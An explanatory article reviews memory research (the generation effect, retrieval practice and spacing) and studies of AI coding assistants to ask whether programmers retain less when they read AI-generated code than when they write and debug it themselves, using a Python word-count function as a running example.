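# Writing and debugging code versus reading AI-generated code: what programmers remember

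## The question, and what it means to retain a programming skill

People usually remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Psychologists found this mostly with words and short texts, long before AI models could write working programs. Whether it also holds for programming now matters in practice, because a learner can finish an exercise by reading AI-generated code instead of writing their own, and the finished exercise looks the same either way.

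Suppose two beginners in the language Python each hand in this function, which counts how often each word occurs in a text:

```python
def count_words(text):
    counts = {}
    for word in text.split():
        if word not in counts:
            counts[word] = 0
        counts[word] += 1
    return counts
```

Given "the cat and the dog", the function returns 2 for "the" and 1 for each of the other words. The curly brackets create an empty dictionary, which in Python is a store of labelled values; here the labels are words and the values are counts. Suppose one beginner wrote the function, got it wrong twice and fixed it, while another asked an AI model for it, read the reply and pasted it in. Both get full marks. A week later, a teacher asks each of them, without their tools, to write the function again, explain its fourth line, or change it to count letters instead of words. What can each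 of them do?

Full marks were a poor guide to understanding even before AI. In autumn 2020, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen asked students in an introductory course about programs they had just submitted (*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, 2021). About a third struggled. On the first exercise, nearly everyone could name the two inputs of their own function, but a third made mistakes about where the inputs' values came from. So the beginner who wrote `count_words` may not understand it very well either.

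### Performance and learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve the word "learning" for relatively permanent changes in what a person knows or can do. Performance is what an observer can measure during or right after practice, including the effect of any help the person has at hand. Either can improve without the other.

The classic demonstration of learning without performance used rats. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put three groups through a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Until then, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once food appeared, its errors dropped almost immediately to the level of the rats that had always found food. The third group had already learned the maze but had no reason to show it before there was food.

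For programmers who use AI, the worry is the opposite, that they may perform well without learning. A randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) places in its top tier of evidence, gives a good example. Students with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had it. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that a second tutor, which gave hints, raised practice grades without lowering exam scores. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work, one by handing the task over and the other by practising with the tool's explanations, and that the difference in skill appears only when they work without the tool.

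*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the case of the two beginners. In it, 55 computing students did three short exercises in C, 29 of them with ChatGPT and 26 with ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89% and the web search group's 69%. All the students then answered ten questions about the exercises without any code in view, and the ChatGPT group scored lower, with 41% to the web search group's 53%. Two days later, the groups scored 39% and 52% on the same questions.

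It's easy to describe this as AI users forgetting what they did, and that would be a mistake. The gap was 12 points at the start and 13 points two days later, a change well within chance. The ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with, and after that both groups held on to what they had about equally well. A researcher who tested only after two days would have seen the 13 points and had no way of telling a poor start from fast forgetting. (There is a wrinkle. Answering the quiz once is itself practice at recalling, so the first test may have slowed forgetting in both groups and hidden a difference that would otherwise have emerged.)

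### How researchers measure retention

Retention is what a person can still recall or do after a delay, but experimenters disagree about how long the delay should be. Pan and Bjork (2020) mean weeks, months and years. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers a task with a Python library they had never used, let half of them use an AI assistant, and quizzed everyone immediately afterwards without it. By Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, a test that soon still measures performance. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the work, acknowledges that the study doesn't resolve whether the quiz predicts longer-term skill. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), which tested beginners after a week, gives some reason for caution. Those who had trained with an AI code generator did slightly better than those who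 hadn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The form of the question also matters. In a recognition test the learner picks the answer from options, while in a recall test the learner has to produce it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used recognition for part of its test. Its 54 students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Afterwards they had to pick which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their own program, so guessing would be right half the time. On a harder item in Bergh and Vassar's quiz, students had to write out a line of their own code from memory. Straight after the session, 85% of the students without ChatGPT could do it accurately, against 48% of those with it. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, so the students without ChatGPT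 lost more on this item. But the share of ChatGPT users who could produce nothing at all rose from 24% to 41%. These results come from a single question, so they can't support strong conclusions.

A test can also return to the practised problem or set a new one. Applying what one has learned to a different problem is called transfer, and it's usually what a programmer wants. For the two beginners, counting letters would be a mild case. Balepur and colleagues had students work without the agent to add features to the game they had just built, such as a new way of winning and a reset button. The students who had used the agent to build the game scored slightly higher, but they had also started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for that, the students who had written their own code did better. Even this test doesn't show a general skill, since a person can know one program well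 and still struggle with another.

It also matters whether students could use AI during the test, and many studies of AI in education don't report this. A high score with ChatGPT available may reflect its output rather than what the student learned. *The Wrong Test* (2026) points out that of the 51 studies behind a much-cited pooled estimate for student performance with ChatGPT, nine clearly barred it during the test, nine allowed it, and 33 didn't report which. An audit of some of the same experiments, in *ChatGPT in Education*, found that only a small minority had a clearly described treatment, a clear comparison group and a valid measure of learning.

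### Reading an effect size

Every study sets its own test, so raw scores from different studies can't be compared directly. Researchers instead compare effect sizes. Kraft (2020) defines an effect size as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Researchers write it as d, or as g when they add a slight correction for small samples.

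Say two classes take a quiz on `count_words`. The first class averages 56 points and the second 50, and the standard deviation in both is 15. Then d = (56 − 50) / 15 = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of the second class scored below the first class's average, which is 0.4 standard deviations above their own. If the two averages were equal, the figure would be 50%.

Bergh and Vassar's gap on the immediate quiz is g = 0.71, which means the average student without ChatGPT scored higher than about 76% of the ChatGPT group. That is a large effect by the standards of education research, but the estimate is imprecise because the study had only 55 students. By the usual approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

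### The parts of a programming skill

"Can program" covers several abilities. Xie, Loksa and colleagues (2019), in *A theory of instruction for introductory programming skills*, argue that teachers should separate them and teach them step by step. Five are enough here, and `count_words` calls on all of them:

- Syntax is the written form of the language, such as the colon at the end of the `for` line.
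- Concepts are the ideas behind the code, such as what a dictionary is and why it suits counting.
- Tracing means working through code by hand and predicting what it does. After "the cat and the", what does `counts` contain?
- Writing means composing code that meets a stated purpose.
- Debugging means finding out why code goes wrong, and putting it right.

The abilities to trace, explain and write code tend to go together. *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the correlation with exam data from more than 600 students, though several different orderings of the skills fitted the data about equally well. Practicing one skill can also improve another. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites experiments in which tracing exercises improved students' later writing.

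Debugging is the programming skill most often separate from the others. *Debugging*, a study of 21 students at seven colleges and universities, reports that most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but some of the good programmers couldn't debug. Debugging itself involves two skills, finding a fault and repairing it. In *Context-Specific Instruction*, Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025) tested only the first. Their students had to identify the one faulty statement in a program and could not change the code. The researchers tested them again three weeks later.

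This limits what a single quiz can show. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, reading code and concepts. They left out writing code because, they argued, a programmer can fix syntax errors with a quick search or an AI query. That may be sensible when testing people who will mostly supervise AI-written code, but it means their result is not direct evidence of whether the developers could have written the code again.

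### One function, met five ways

A learner can encounter `count_words` in at least five ways, which differ in how much the learner types and how much the learner has to come up with.

| Way of meeting it | What is in view | What the learner types | What the learner must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | The whole function | Nothing | Only as much attention as they choose to give |
| Copy-type it | The whole function | Every character | Accurate copying |
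| Fill in a missing line | All the other lines | One line | The idea for that line, and its syntax |
| Write it from memory | The task alone | Every character | The plan, every line and their order |
| Repair a broken version | A faulty function and its wrong output | Perhaps one line | A trace, a theory of the fault and a fix |

To fill in a missing `counts[word] = 0`, a learner has to see that without it, the next line would add 1 to an entry that doesn't exist yet, and Python would stop with an error. Typing the answer takes a few seconds. Copy-typing the whole function takes many times as many keystrokes, but a learner can do it accurately while thinking about something else. People who talk about "writing code by hand" often don't distinguish typing the code from coming up with the idea.

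In the broken version, `counts = {}` is inside the loop. The program still runs, but for "the cat and the dog" it returns only a count of 1 for "dog". The learner has to notice that only the last word is in the result, suspect that something resets the dictionary on every pass, find the line and move it back. Almost all of the work is tracing and reasoning. A learner could become good at this and still be unable to write the function from scratch.

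Writing from memory also draws on different knowledge than the first beginner used. That beginner had never seen `count_words` and had to devise it, whereas someone writing from memory has studied the function and is recalling it.

### The argument to be tested

Brown, Hermans and Margulieux, in *Ten things software developers should learn about learning*, give an everyday version of the argument. A developer who needs a database join (a command that combines two tables), looks the code up every time, inserts it and moves on is unlikely to learn much about joins. Spelled out for AI, the argument needs four premises:

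1. Producing something leaves a better memory than reading it.
2. This holds for skills as complex as programming.
3. Working from AI output is psychologically close to reading.
4. The resulting gap lasts, and it matters.

The premise about producing and reading rests on two findings from memory research. People remember material better when they produce it than when they read it (the generation effect), and recalling something they have already studied helps them learn it (retrieval practice). These findings may not carry over to programming, because `count_words` has half a dozen parts that make sense only together, while a pair of words has just two. A beginner struggling to hold all of those parts in mind may have little attention left for learning any of them.

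The comparison between AI use and reading seems weaker, because the second beginner wrote a request and might have questioned or changed the reply. Reading can also mean different activities. Brown and colleagues also advise beginners to read and understand a lot of code, because experts know many familiar patterns. That advice is consistent with their warning about joins only if reading to understand code is quite different from glancing at it before pasting it.

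An experiment can find that students remember more when they write code themselves, even if producing the code isn't the reason. Bergh and Vassar's students spent about 24 minutes on the exercises without ChatGPT and about 16 with it. The extra eight minutes could account for some of the difference in recall.

The gap may not matter. Two days is too short to show that it lasts, and a programmer who always has an AI model available may never need to write `count_words` unaided. Brown and colleagues distinguish the beginner who never learned the details from the expert who learned them once and now looks them up. Neither can write the line from memory, but the expert still knows what it should do and can tell when the AI model has got it wrong.

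## The generation effect: producing an answer instead of reading it

People believed that they learn better by doing long before there was good evidence for it. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) looked for that evidence and found that earlier experiments couldn't settle the question. Some had let people make up their own answers, and people may choose words that are easy for them to remember. In a fair test, the people who produce a word and the people who read it must end up with the same word.

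They solved this by leaving the students almost no choice of answer. One student saw a card with "rapid" and the letter "f", knew that the rule was "synonym", and had to come up with "fast", while another saw a card with both words. Each said both words aloud once, so the only difference was whether the student had produced "fast" or read it.

### The 1978 experiments

In the first experiment, 24 psychology students each went through 100 cards, 20 for each of five rules: associated words (lamp and light), members of a category (ruby and diamond), opposites, synonyms and rhymes. In a recognition test straight afterwards, they saw the second word from each card next to two new words and had to circle the one from the card. The students who had generated the words recognised more of them than the students who had read them, and felt surer of their answers. It made no difference whether they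 had worked at their own pace or had four seconds per card.

The other four experiments changed the conditions. When 12 students each generated some words and read others, they recognised more of the generated ones, even when nobody had told them to expect a test. With rhyming pairs, generating "cave" from "save" helped students recognise "cave" but not "save". Students also recalled more generated words without a prompt over five rounds of study and testing, though the gap narrowed in the last two. In the fifth experiment, students saw one word of each rhyming pair and had to recall the other. Averaged over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of the words they had read, a real but modest difference.

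The repeated rounds let Slamecka and Graf check whether students were learning more generated words each time or were better at retaining the ones they had already learned, and early on students did both. But only minutes passed between rounds, so we can infer little from this about forgetting over weeks.

Speaking can't explain the difference, because both groups said the words aloud. Writing can't explain it either, because in Hirshman and Bjork's *The Generation Effect* (1988), both groups wrote down both words and the people who had generated them still recalled more. For a programmer, the equivalent would be a benefit from producing the idea, beyond any benefit from typing it.

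Generating a word also differs from retrieval practice, in which people recall something they studied earlier, although Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) point out that the two look similar. Slamecka and Graf's students found "fast" in their general knowledge of English rather than recalling it from an earlier card.

### How large the effect is

In *The generation effect*, Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 445 effect sizes from 86 studies. The average was 0.40, the same as the gap between the two classes in the earlier quiz example.

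The largest review, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020), analysed 310 experiments from 126 articles. Each of its 1,653 "estimates" is the average score in one condition, either reading or generating, and together they make 804 comparisons. On average, people remembered 48% of what they had read and 58% of what they had generated. Smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. After allowing for this, McCurdy and colleagues put the gain at 8 percentage points instead of 10. People who came up with the answer without saying or writing it still remembered about 7 points more than readers.

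Programs are more like whole texts than like word pairs. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) pooled 20 studies with 3,551 participants that compared reading a text with reconstructing it, such as by filling in missing letters or putting shuffled sentences back in order. The average effect was g = 0.41 in favor of reconstructing. Only one of the 20 studies appeared in either of the earlier reviews, so this evidence is mostly separate from theirs.

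Reconstructing a text usually takes longer than reading it, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the generation effect. The effect was 0.45 in experiments that limited the time in both conditions, and 0.37 in those where people took as long as they liked. So generating can help without extra time, although extra time could still be the reason for Bergh and Vassar's result.

The estimate of 0.41 may be too high. The average was 0.63 in studies up to 2000 and 0.28 in later ones. Correcting for unpublished studies with one method also lowered the overall estimate to 0.28, though another method showed no sign of publication bias. An estimate nearer 0.3 seems safer for texts. For texts of more than 900 words, Schindler and Richter found almost no effect (0.05), although they had only 12 effect sizes.

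Most of these studies also tested readers on what the text explicitly stated. Only six effect sizes came from tests of what readers could infer or piece together from it, and their average, 0.21, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This gap matters because programmers need to understand how code works more than they need to remember its wording.

### Why generating might help

McCurdy and colleagues tested several explanations by checking whether the benefit was larger in the conditions where each one predicts it should be. Their main comparisons were these:

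| Comparison | Gain from generating, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the generation task | 17.7 if easy, 17.1 if hard |
| Type of test | 14.4 for recognition, 13.2 for recall with a prompt, 9.5 for recall without one |
| Material | 20.8 for numbers, 13.3 for words, 0.4 for nonwords |
| Who read and who generated | 14.4 if the same people did both, 7.3 if different people did |
| Delay before the test | 10.0 if immediate, 16.4 if longer than a day |

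Effort doesn't seem to explain the generation effect. If people remembered generated answers better because generating is harder work, hard generation tasks should help more than easy ones, and they didn't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the original experimenters each defined "hard" in their own way. But Slamecka and Graf's rhyming results also count against effort. Students had to attend to "save" to find a rhyme for it, yet generating the rhyme didn't make "save" any easier to recognise.

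Hirshman and Bjork proposed that generating a word strengthens both the memory of the word and its link to the prompt. They gave 80 students lists of 14 word pairs. Half the students read the complete pairs, and the other half filled in missing vowels in the second word of each pair. With the first word as a prompt, the students who had filled in the vowels later recalled 88% of the second words and the readers recalled 66%. Without a prompt the figures were 43% and 36%, a smaller gap that was statistically reliable only when the researchers pooled several experiments. A link is most useful when the prompt is present, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if generating strengthens links as well as words.

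Hirshman and Bjork repeated the prompted test after 48 hours to check whether the gap was larger with prompts only because that test was easier. Scores were lower, but the gap was still 59% to 39%. McCurdy and colleagues conclude that this two-part explanation has the best support of those they tested, though it doesn't explain why some ways of generating work better than others.

For texts, by contrast, Schindler and Richter found the largest benefit in recall without prompts (0.60) and a smaller one with prompts (0.27). They explain this by transfer-appropriate processing, the principle that memory is best when the test uses the same mental processes as studying did. Before most of the prompted tests, participants had filled in missing letters, which draws attention to individual words and statements. The tests then often required something else, such as explaining a concept.

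What people remember about the circumstances in which they saw a word supports this principle more directly. Generating a word rather than reading it made people 8 points better at remembering details such as where they had learned it, but about 5 points worse at remembering its colour or typeface. This makes sense if finding a synonym makes people think about meaning, while reading keeps more of their attention on the letters.

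Generating may help most when it makes people do something the material doesn't already encourage. Readers of a factual text tend to take in separate facts and miss how they fit together, so putting shuffled sentences in order should help them more than filling in missing letters. The effect was indeed larger for ordering sentences (0.77) than for filling in letters (0.23). Readers of a story already follow how events connect, so they might gain more from filling in letters, which draws attention to details. The average effect was larger for letters (0.57) than for sentences (0.36), but the difference could easily be chance.

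### Limits of the effect

Generating an answer helps memory only when the material means something to the person generating it. McCurdy and colleagues found essentially no benefit for nonwords such as "dand". Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found that generating helped people remember "cheesecake" but not "cheese ketchup", even though both consist of ordinary words, and concluded that the item must form a single unit for the learner. But people can learn to treat new material as meaningful. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extends the effect to invented vocabulary and to multiplication, which is closer to a programming skill than a word list is.

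The size of the effect also depends heavily on whether the same people read and generate. When Hirshman and Bjork had people generate some words in a list and read the others, people recalled 41% of the generated words and 13% of the read ones without prompts. When one group had generated all the words and another had read them all, the figures were 43% and 36%. Mixing the list hardly changed recall of the generated words but greatly reduced recall of the read ones, probably because people paid less attention to the read words and then had trouble recalling them among the generated ones.

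The two beginners with `count_words` are separate people, so the relevant gain in McCurdy's review is about 7 points rather than 14. A learner who writes some functions and pastes in others is closer to the mixed list, and might remember the pasted ones especially badly.

Readers can also close some of the gap by thinking harder. Hirshman and Bjork describe an experiment by Donaldson and Bass in which everyone, readers included, rated how closely the two words in each pair were related. Afterwards, those who had generated the words no longer had an advantage in prompted recall. Critics replied that the rating had also improved the generators' scores, so generating must do more than make people check how the words are related. In McCurdy's review, readers did better if they knew a test was coming, while generators did equally well either way. Someone who asks an AI model for code to finish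 an exercise probably isn't reading it with a test in mind.

People remembered about 64% of what they generated when the task had few constraints, and 53% when it supplied a rule, a prompt word and some of the letters. These scores cover only generated material and come from different experiments, so they don't show whether freer tasks have a larger advantage over reading. Freer tasks also let people choose answers they find memorable, a problem Slamecka and Graf set out to avoid. McCurdy and colleagues cite newer experiments that controlled for this and still found an advantage for freer tasks.

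People in these experiments rarely failed to generate the right word. Slamecka and Graf's students made mistakes on about 6% of the cards in the first experiment, and the researchers excluded those words from the scoring. Hirshman and Bjork's students made almost no mistakes. Gardiner and Hampton mention an experiment by Slamecka and Fevreiski in which the effect appeared even when people couldn't generate the word, and later research on wrong guesses and corrections explores this much further. Still, the averages mostly describe people who got the answer right at once, which beginners writing code often fail to do.

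The evidence that generating an answer improves initial memory is much stronger than the evidence that it slows forgetting. In McCurdy's review, the gain was larger after more than a day, which suggests slower forgetting, but relatively few experiments waited that long, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Schindler and Richter found no such growth for texts. The effect was 0.46 on immediate tests and 0.33 after one or two weeks, and the difference wasn't significant.

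### Filling in the word-count function

Most of this evidence concerns words and texts, and none of the three reviews covers program code. Applying it to `count_words` therefore takes some guesswork. Suppose a learner gets the function with one of these gaps:

```python
    for word in text.s____():     # one token missing
        if word not in counts:
            ________________      # one line missing
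```

A token is the smallest unit of code, such as a name or a symbol. Supplying the token `split` here is much like finding "fast" from "rapid" and "f". If generating strengthens the item and its link to the prompt, the learner should better remember `split` and that it goes with `text`. The theory gives no reason to expect them to remember more about the dictionary or the order of the lines.

To supply the missing line, `counts[word] = 0`, the learner has to connect the condition above it with the addition below it. Hirshman and Bjork's theory predicts that this helps most when the learner next sees `if word not in counts:` and has to say what follows, and less when they face an empty screen. The learner should also be better at explaining the condition, one of the things the teacher asked for, because they had to understand it to fill the gap.

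Writing the whole function means generating every line, the links between the lines and their order. Most of the theories predict, for different reasons, that the learner who writes will do better, at least if the later test is to write the function again. If effort is the reason, making the `split` gap harder to fill, say by scrambling the word's letters, should also help. If practice helps by matching the test, unscrambling letters would mostly be practice in spelling, and putting the function's shuffled lines in order would be better preparation for writing it. The results for factual texts suggest that ordering the lines would help more, provided that beginners read code as they read those texts, one piece at a time.

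The analogy with word lists is also weakest when the learner writes the whole function. The learner may fail completely or find a different solution, such as replacing the `if` and the two lines after it with `counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1`. That line is correct, but the learner would then be remembering different material from someone who read the original version. And to a beginner who hasn't yet learned about dictionaries, `counts[word] += 1` may be more like "cheese ketchup" than "cheesecake", because its symbols don't yet form a unit. The word experiments give little reason to expect that generating it would help at that stage, though the same exercise might work well a few weeks later.

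The closest evidence from programming is *Less Talk, More Code*, an experiment with 250 people taking an introductory programming lesson. Some watched a video, some worked through visualisations that traced the code, and some wrote code and got immediate feedback from an AI model. Those who had practised writing code did best on a test that required writing new code. That fits the generation effect, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate it. The feedback alone may have helped the writers, and the test required the same activity they had just practised, so transfer-appropriate processing would predict the same result.

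## Retrieval practice: recalling what has been studied

When a learner fills the gap in `count_words` with `counts[word] = 0`, we can't tell from the answer alone whether they worked out what the line has to do (generation) or remembered it from yesterday's lesson (retrieval).

Karpicke and Zaromb tested whether people remember a word better after deliberately recalling it than after filling it in without trying to recall it. Sixty students first saw 40 words, such as "love", with no instruction to learn them. One group then read each word again beside a related one, as in "heart – love". A second group saw "heart – l_v_" and typed the first word that came to mind. A third group saw the same prompts but had to recall a word from the list. The second and third groups each filled in just over 70% of the words correctly, taking about four seconds per word, the same time the first group had to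 read each pair. On a later test without prompts, the third group recalled 38% of the words, compared with 28% for the second group and 27% for the first.

So students scored ten points higher when they had found the same answer to the same prompt by searching their memory of an earlier event. Generating the words didn't help in this experiment, but with only 20 students in each group, it could easily have missed the gain of about 7 points that McCurdy's review would predict. In a second experiment, each student read half of the words and filled in the rest. This time generating helped, with 32% recalled against 22% for words students had read, but retrieval helped more, with 40% recalled.

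### When writing code is retrieval

Writing `count_words` is retrieval only when the learner recalls code they have already studied. A learner who studied the function yesterday and writes it today without looking at it is retrieving it, while the first beginner, who had to devise it, was generating it. Someone who retypes it with the original in view or pastes it in is doing neither.

Retrieval doesn't depend on how much a learner types. A learner can retrieve the function by saying it aloud from memory, or by looking at `if word not in counts:` and trying to remember what comes next. A learner who types the whole function but checks the original before each line is mostly copying.

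Ordinary programming often combines retrieval and generation. A few weeks later, the learner may have forgotten `count_words` but remember that dictionaries are good for counting and that a new entry needs a starting value. They retrieve those two ideas and generate the rest. This makes it hard to tell the retrieval effect from the generation effect when a student writes a program for homework.

In Karpicke and Zaromb's third experiment, students saw word pairs in six sets of eight, and after three of the sets they had to put the pairs back in their original order. Students who had read the words got 56% of the order right, while those who had generated or recalled them got only about 26%. This might worry a programmer, because programs depend on order, but the order of the word pairs was arbitrary. In code, `counts = {}` comes before the loop for a reason, and a learner who knows the reason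 can reconstruct the order. Someone who writes out a whole function from memory also practises the order, which the students recalling single words did not.

### Rereading wins first and loses later

The best-known experiments on retrieval used short texts. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read one passage about the sun and another about sea otters, each for seven minutes. The students then reread one passage for another seven minutes. For the other, they got a sheet with only its title and wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. They took a final test of the same kind five minutes, two days or a week later.

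In a second experiment, 180 students each spent four periods reading or recalling one passage, with the split between the two varying among students. The table shows how much of the passage students recalled on the final test in each experiment.

| Practice | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, recalled once | 75% | 68% | 56% |
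| Read in all four periods | 83% | not tested | 40% |
| Read in three periods, recalled in one | 78% | not tested | 56% |
| Read in one period, recalled in three | 71% | not tested | 61% |

Five minutes after practice, students who had read more remembered more. A week later, the order had reversed. Students who read in all four periods read the passage about 14 times. Those who read in only one period read it three or four times, but remembered 50% more after a week.

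Rereading has an advantage over testing at first because, as Roediger and Karpicke note in *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (2018), it shows students the whole passage again, while a test without feedback re-exposes them only to what they can recall, which was about 70% of it. Repeating something several times in a row also tends to help for a short while. It is less clear why the advantage later disappears.

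Rereading may help more on an immediate test, and recall practice more on a later one, because recalling strengthens fewer facts but strengthens each of them more. Suppose a passage contains ten facts, which after one reading have strengths in memory from 1 to 10, and a student can recall any fact with a strength of at least 4. Rereading adds 2 to the strength of every fact. Recalling adds 5 to each of the seven facts the student can recall and nothing to the other three. On a test a few minutes later, a student who reread can recall nine facts and a student who practised recalling can recall seven. If every fact then loses 6 over the next week, the student who reread can recall three facts and the other student can recall six.

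The numbers are invented, but the reasoning comes from the bifurcation model, named for the way a test splits the material into facts that become much stronger and facts that stay as they were. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, finds that the model fits the results of many experiments.

The model also shows how learning less can look like forgetting faster. Roediger and Karpicke's students who only read lost about half of what they had known five minutes after studying, while those who recalled three times lost 14%. A gap like this doesn't have to come from a difference in the speed of forgetting. In the invented example, every fact faded at the same speed, but the rereader's facts were only just strong enough to recall at the start, which the first test couldn't show.

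In experiments with programmers, a test at the end of the session could therefore miss a benefit of recalling, or even show a disadvantage. Recalling a passage just once, without feedback, made a difference a week later, which strengthens the earlier suspicion that Bergh and Vassar's first quiz affected the results of their second.

### How large the testing effect is, and when it appears

Rowland combined 159 effect sizes from 61 laboratory studies, all of which compared a practice test with an equal amount of time spent restudying. The average was g = 0.50 in favour of testing, and about four in five of the effects were positive. The average hides a lot of variation:

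| What varied | Advantage of testing over restudying (g) |
|---|---|
| Feedback after the practice test | 0.73 with feedback, 0.39 without |
| Share recalled in practice, without feedback | 0.03 if half or less, 0.29 if 51–75%, 0.56 if more |
| Type of practice test | 0.36 for recognition, 0.72 for recall with a prompt, 0.81 for recall without one |
| Delay before the final test | 0.41 if under a day, 0.69 if a day or more |
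| Who restudied and who took the test | 0.43 if the same people did both, 0.69 if different people did |

(The figures for the type of practice test come only from studies in which learners got feedback or recalled more than 75% of the material. Otherwise the comparison would mix up the type of test with how often people failed it.)

The most important figure for beginners is the 0.03 benefit for people who could recall no more than half of the material and never saw the answers. They gained essentially nothing over people who restudied it. A beginner who tries to rewrite `count_words`, remembers the first two lines and gives up is in the same position.

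Programmers get some feedback when they run their code. If `counts[word] = 0` is missing, Python stops with an error. But "feedback" in Rowland's review means seeing the original material again, and an error message doesn't show the missing line. To get the benefit in the table, the learner would have to open the original function after trying to write it. Feedback may work even better after a delay. The effect was 1.38 in the six experiments that delayed it, compared with 0.66 when it came immediately. But six is a small number, and the delays before the final test may also have differed.

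Publication bias seems to be less of a problem here than for the generation effect. The average effect size was 0.58 in published studies and 0.25 in unpublished ones, but most of the unpublished studies gave no feedback, and their participants often recalled little. Among studies with feedback or high recall, the average was 0.66 in published studies and 0.60 in unpublished ones.

Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan (2017), in *Rethinking the Use of Tests*, used a wider range of comparison groups, including people who did something unrelated or never saw the material again. Their review covered 118 studies, according to Sparks (2017), in *Assessment Report Roundup*. Like Rowland's, it found that testing helps more when the final test is over a day away. It also found multiple-choice practice at least as good as recall. The two reviews differ on feedback, which added only slightly to the benefit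 in the 2017 review, according to The Learning Scientists' *New Meta-analysis of 217 Retrieval Practice Studies*. This difference may come partly from how often learners fail, because someone who recalls nearly everything has little to gain from seeing the answers.

The effect also appears in classrooms, which Rowland left out. Shanks, Don and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, cite a pooled effect of 0.50 for quizzes in real courses. In one study they describe, middle-school pupils had regular multiple-choice quizzes on half of their social studies course. In the end-of-semester exam, the pupils scored 79% on that half and 67% on the other. However, a student who picks a wrong answer in a multiple-choice quiz may remember it and give it again later.

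Retrieval practice doesn't benefit all students equally. *Enhancing Student Learning in Research and Educational Practice* (Kubik et al., 2021) describes a university biology class in which the strongest students learned more by recalling information than by copying it down, while middling and weaker students learned more by copying. Perhaps they couldn't recall enough for the practice to work, which would fit Rowland's results, but weaker students differ from stronger ones in many other ways. Average results alone don't justify telling a struggling beginner to put an example away and write it from memory. Rereading is also a weak method to compare recall against, and studying worked examples (problems with their complete solutions) may be a better use of a beginner's time.

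### Spacing the attempts

Someone who plans to recall `count_words` several times also has to decide when. Spacing means spreading practice over several sessions instead of packing it into one. *Evaluation of a Practice System Supporting Distributed Practice for Novice Programming Students* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which some students worked through ten mathematics problems in one session and others did the same problems in two sessions over two weeks. Four weeks after finishing, the students who had spread the problems out did better.

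Recall benefits from spacing too. Rowland cites work by Pyc and Rawson in which people remembered more when more time passed between successful recalls, although each further recall added less than the one before. Waiting makes recall harder, which helps up to a point, but waiting too long makes recall fail, and failing without feedback doesn't help. Restudying the material between attempts avoids this problem. Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, had students learn lists of words. Repeated testing led to better recall a week later than repeated studying, and alternating the two worked best.

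For example, a programmer might study `count_words` today, write it from memory tomorrow, compare the result with the original, and try again a few days later.

The evidence is less consistent for skills than for facts. Li and colleagues cite a nine-week study of mathematics lessons in which primary-school children learned more from massed practice (practice packed closely together). They also cite research by Suzuki and DeKeyser in which massed practice was at least as good for procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. Programming requires both facts and skills, since a learner has to remember that `split` separates a text into words and be able to trace a loop.

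### Why recalling might help

One possible explanation is retrieval effort, the idea that the harder it is to recall something successfully, the stronger the memory becomes. Effort explained little about the generation effect, where hard tasks helped no more than easy ones, but it fits the results on retrieval practice better. Recall helps more than recognition, which is usually easier. Among the studies in Rowland's review that gave feedback, the effect was also largest where people had recalled half or less in practice (0.99) and smallest where they had recalled more than three quarters (0.40). However, effort doesn't explain what changes in memory.

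According to the elaborative retrieval hypothesis, searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind, and these later serve as extra cues for recalling it. Someone trying to remember the fourth line of `count_words` might think of the error that Python gives without it, and that error could later remind them of the line. Rowland found only limited support for this hypothesis. Testing helped about equally whether or not the words in a pair were related. Testing has also helped people learn maps and draw Chinese characters, where related words seem less likely to explain the benefit.

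Lehman, Smith and Karpicke (2014), in *Toward an Episodic Context Account of Retrieval-Based Learning*, instead propose that when people think back to the occasion on which they learned something, their memory of that occasion changes, which helps them search their memory more precisely next time. Karpicke and Zaromb's first experiment fits this account well, because the two groups who filled in letters differed only in whether they were thinking back.

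Roediger and Karpicke suggested that transfer-appropriate processing might play a part, since students who practise recalling a passage are practising exactly what the final test requires. If that were the main reason for the effect, the effect should be larger when the practice test and the final test are of the same type. In Rowland's review, it was 0.46 when the types matched and 0.58 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

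That last result is encouraging for programmers, who rarely need to write the same function twice, although answering a different type of question about the same material requires only a little transfer. Pan and Rickard pooled the research on transfer more broadly in 2018 and found an average effect of about d = 0.40, so recalling something does seem to help people use it elsewhere.

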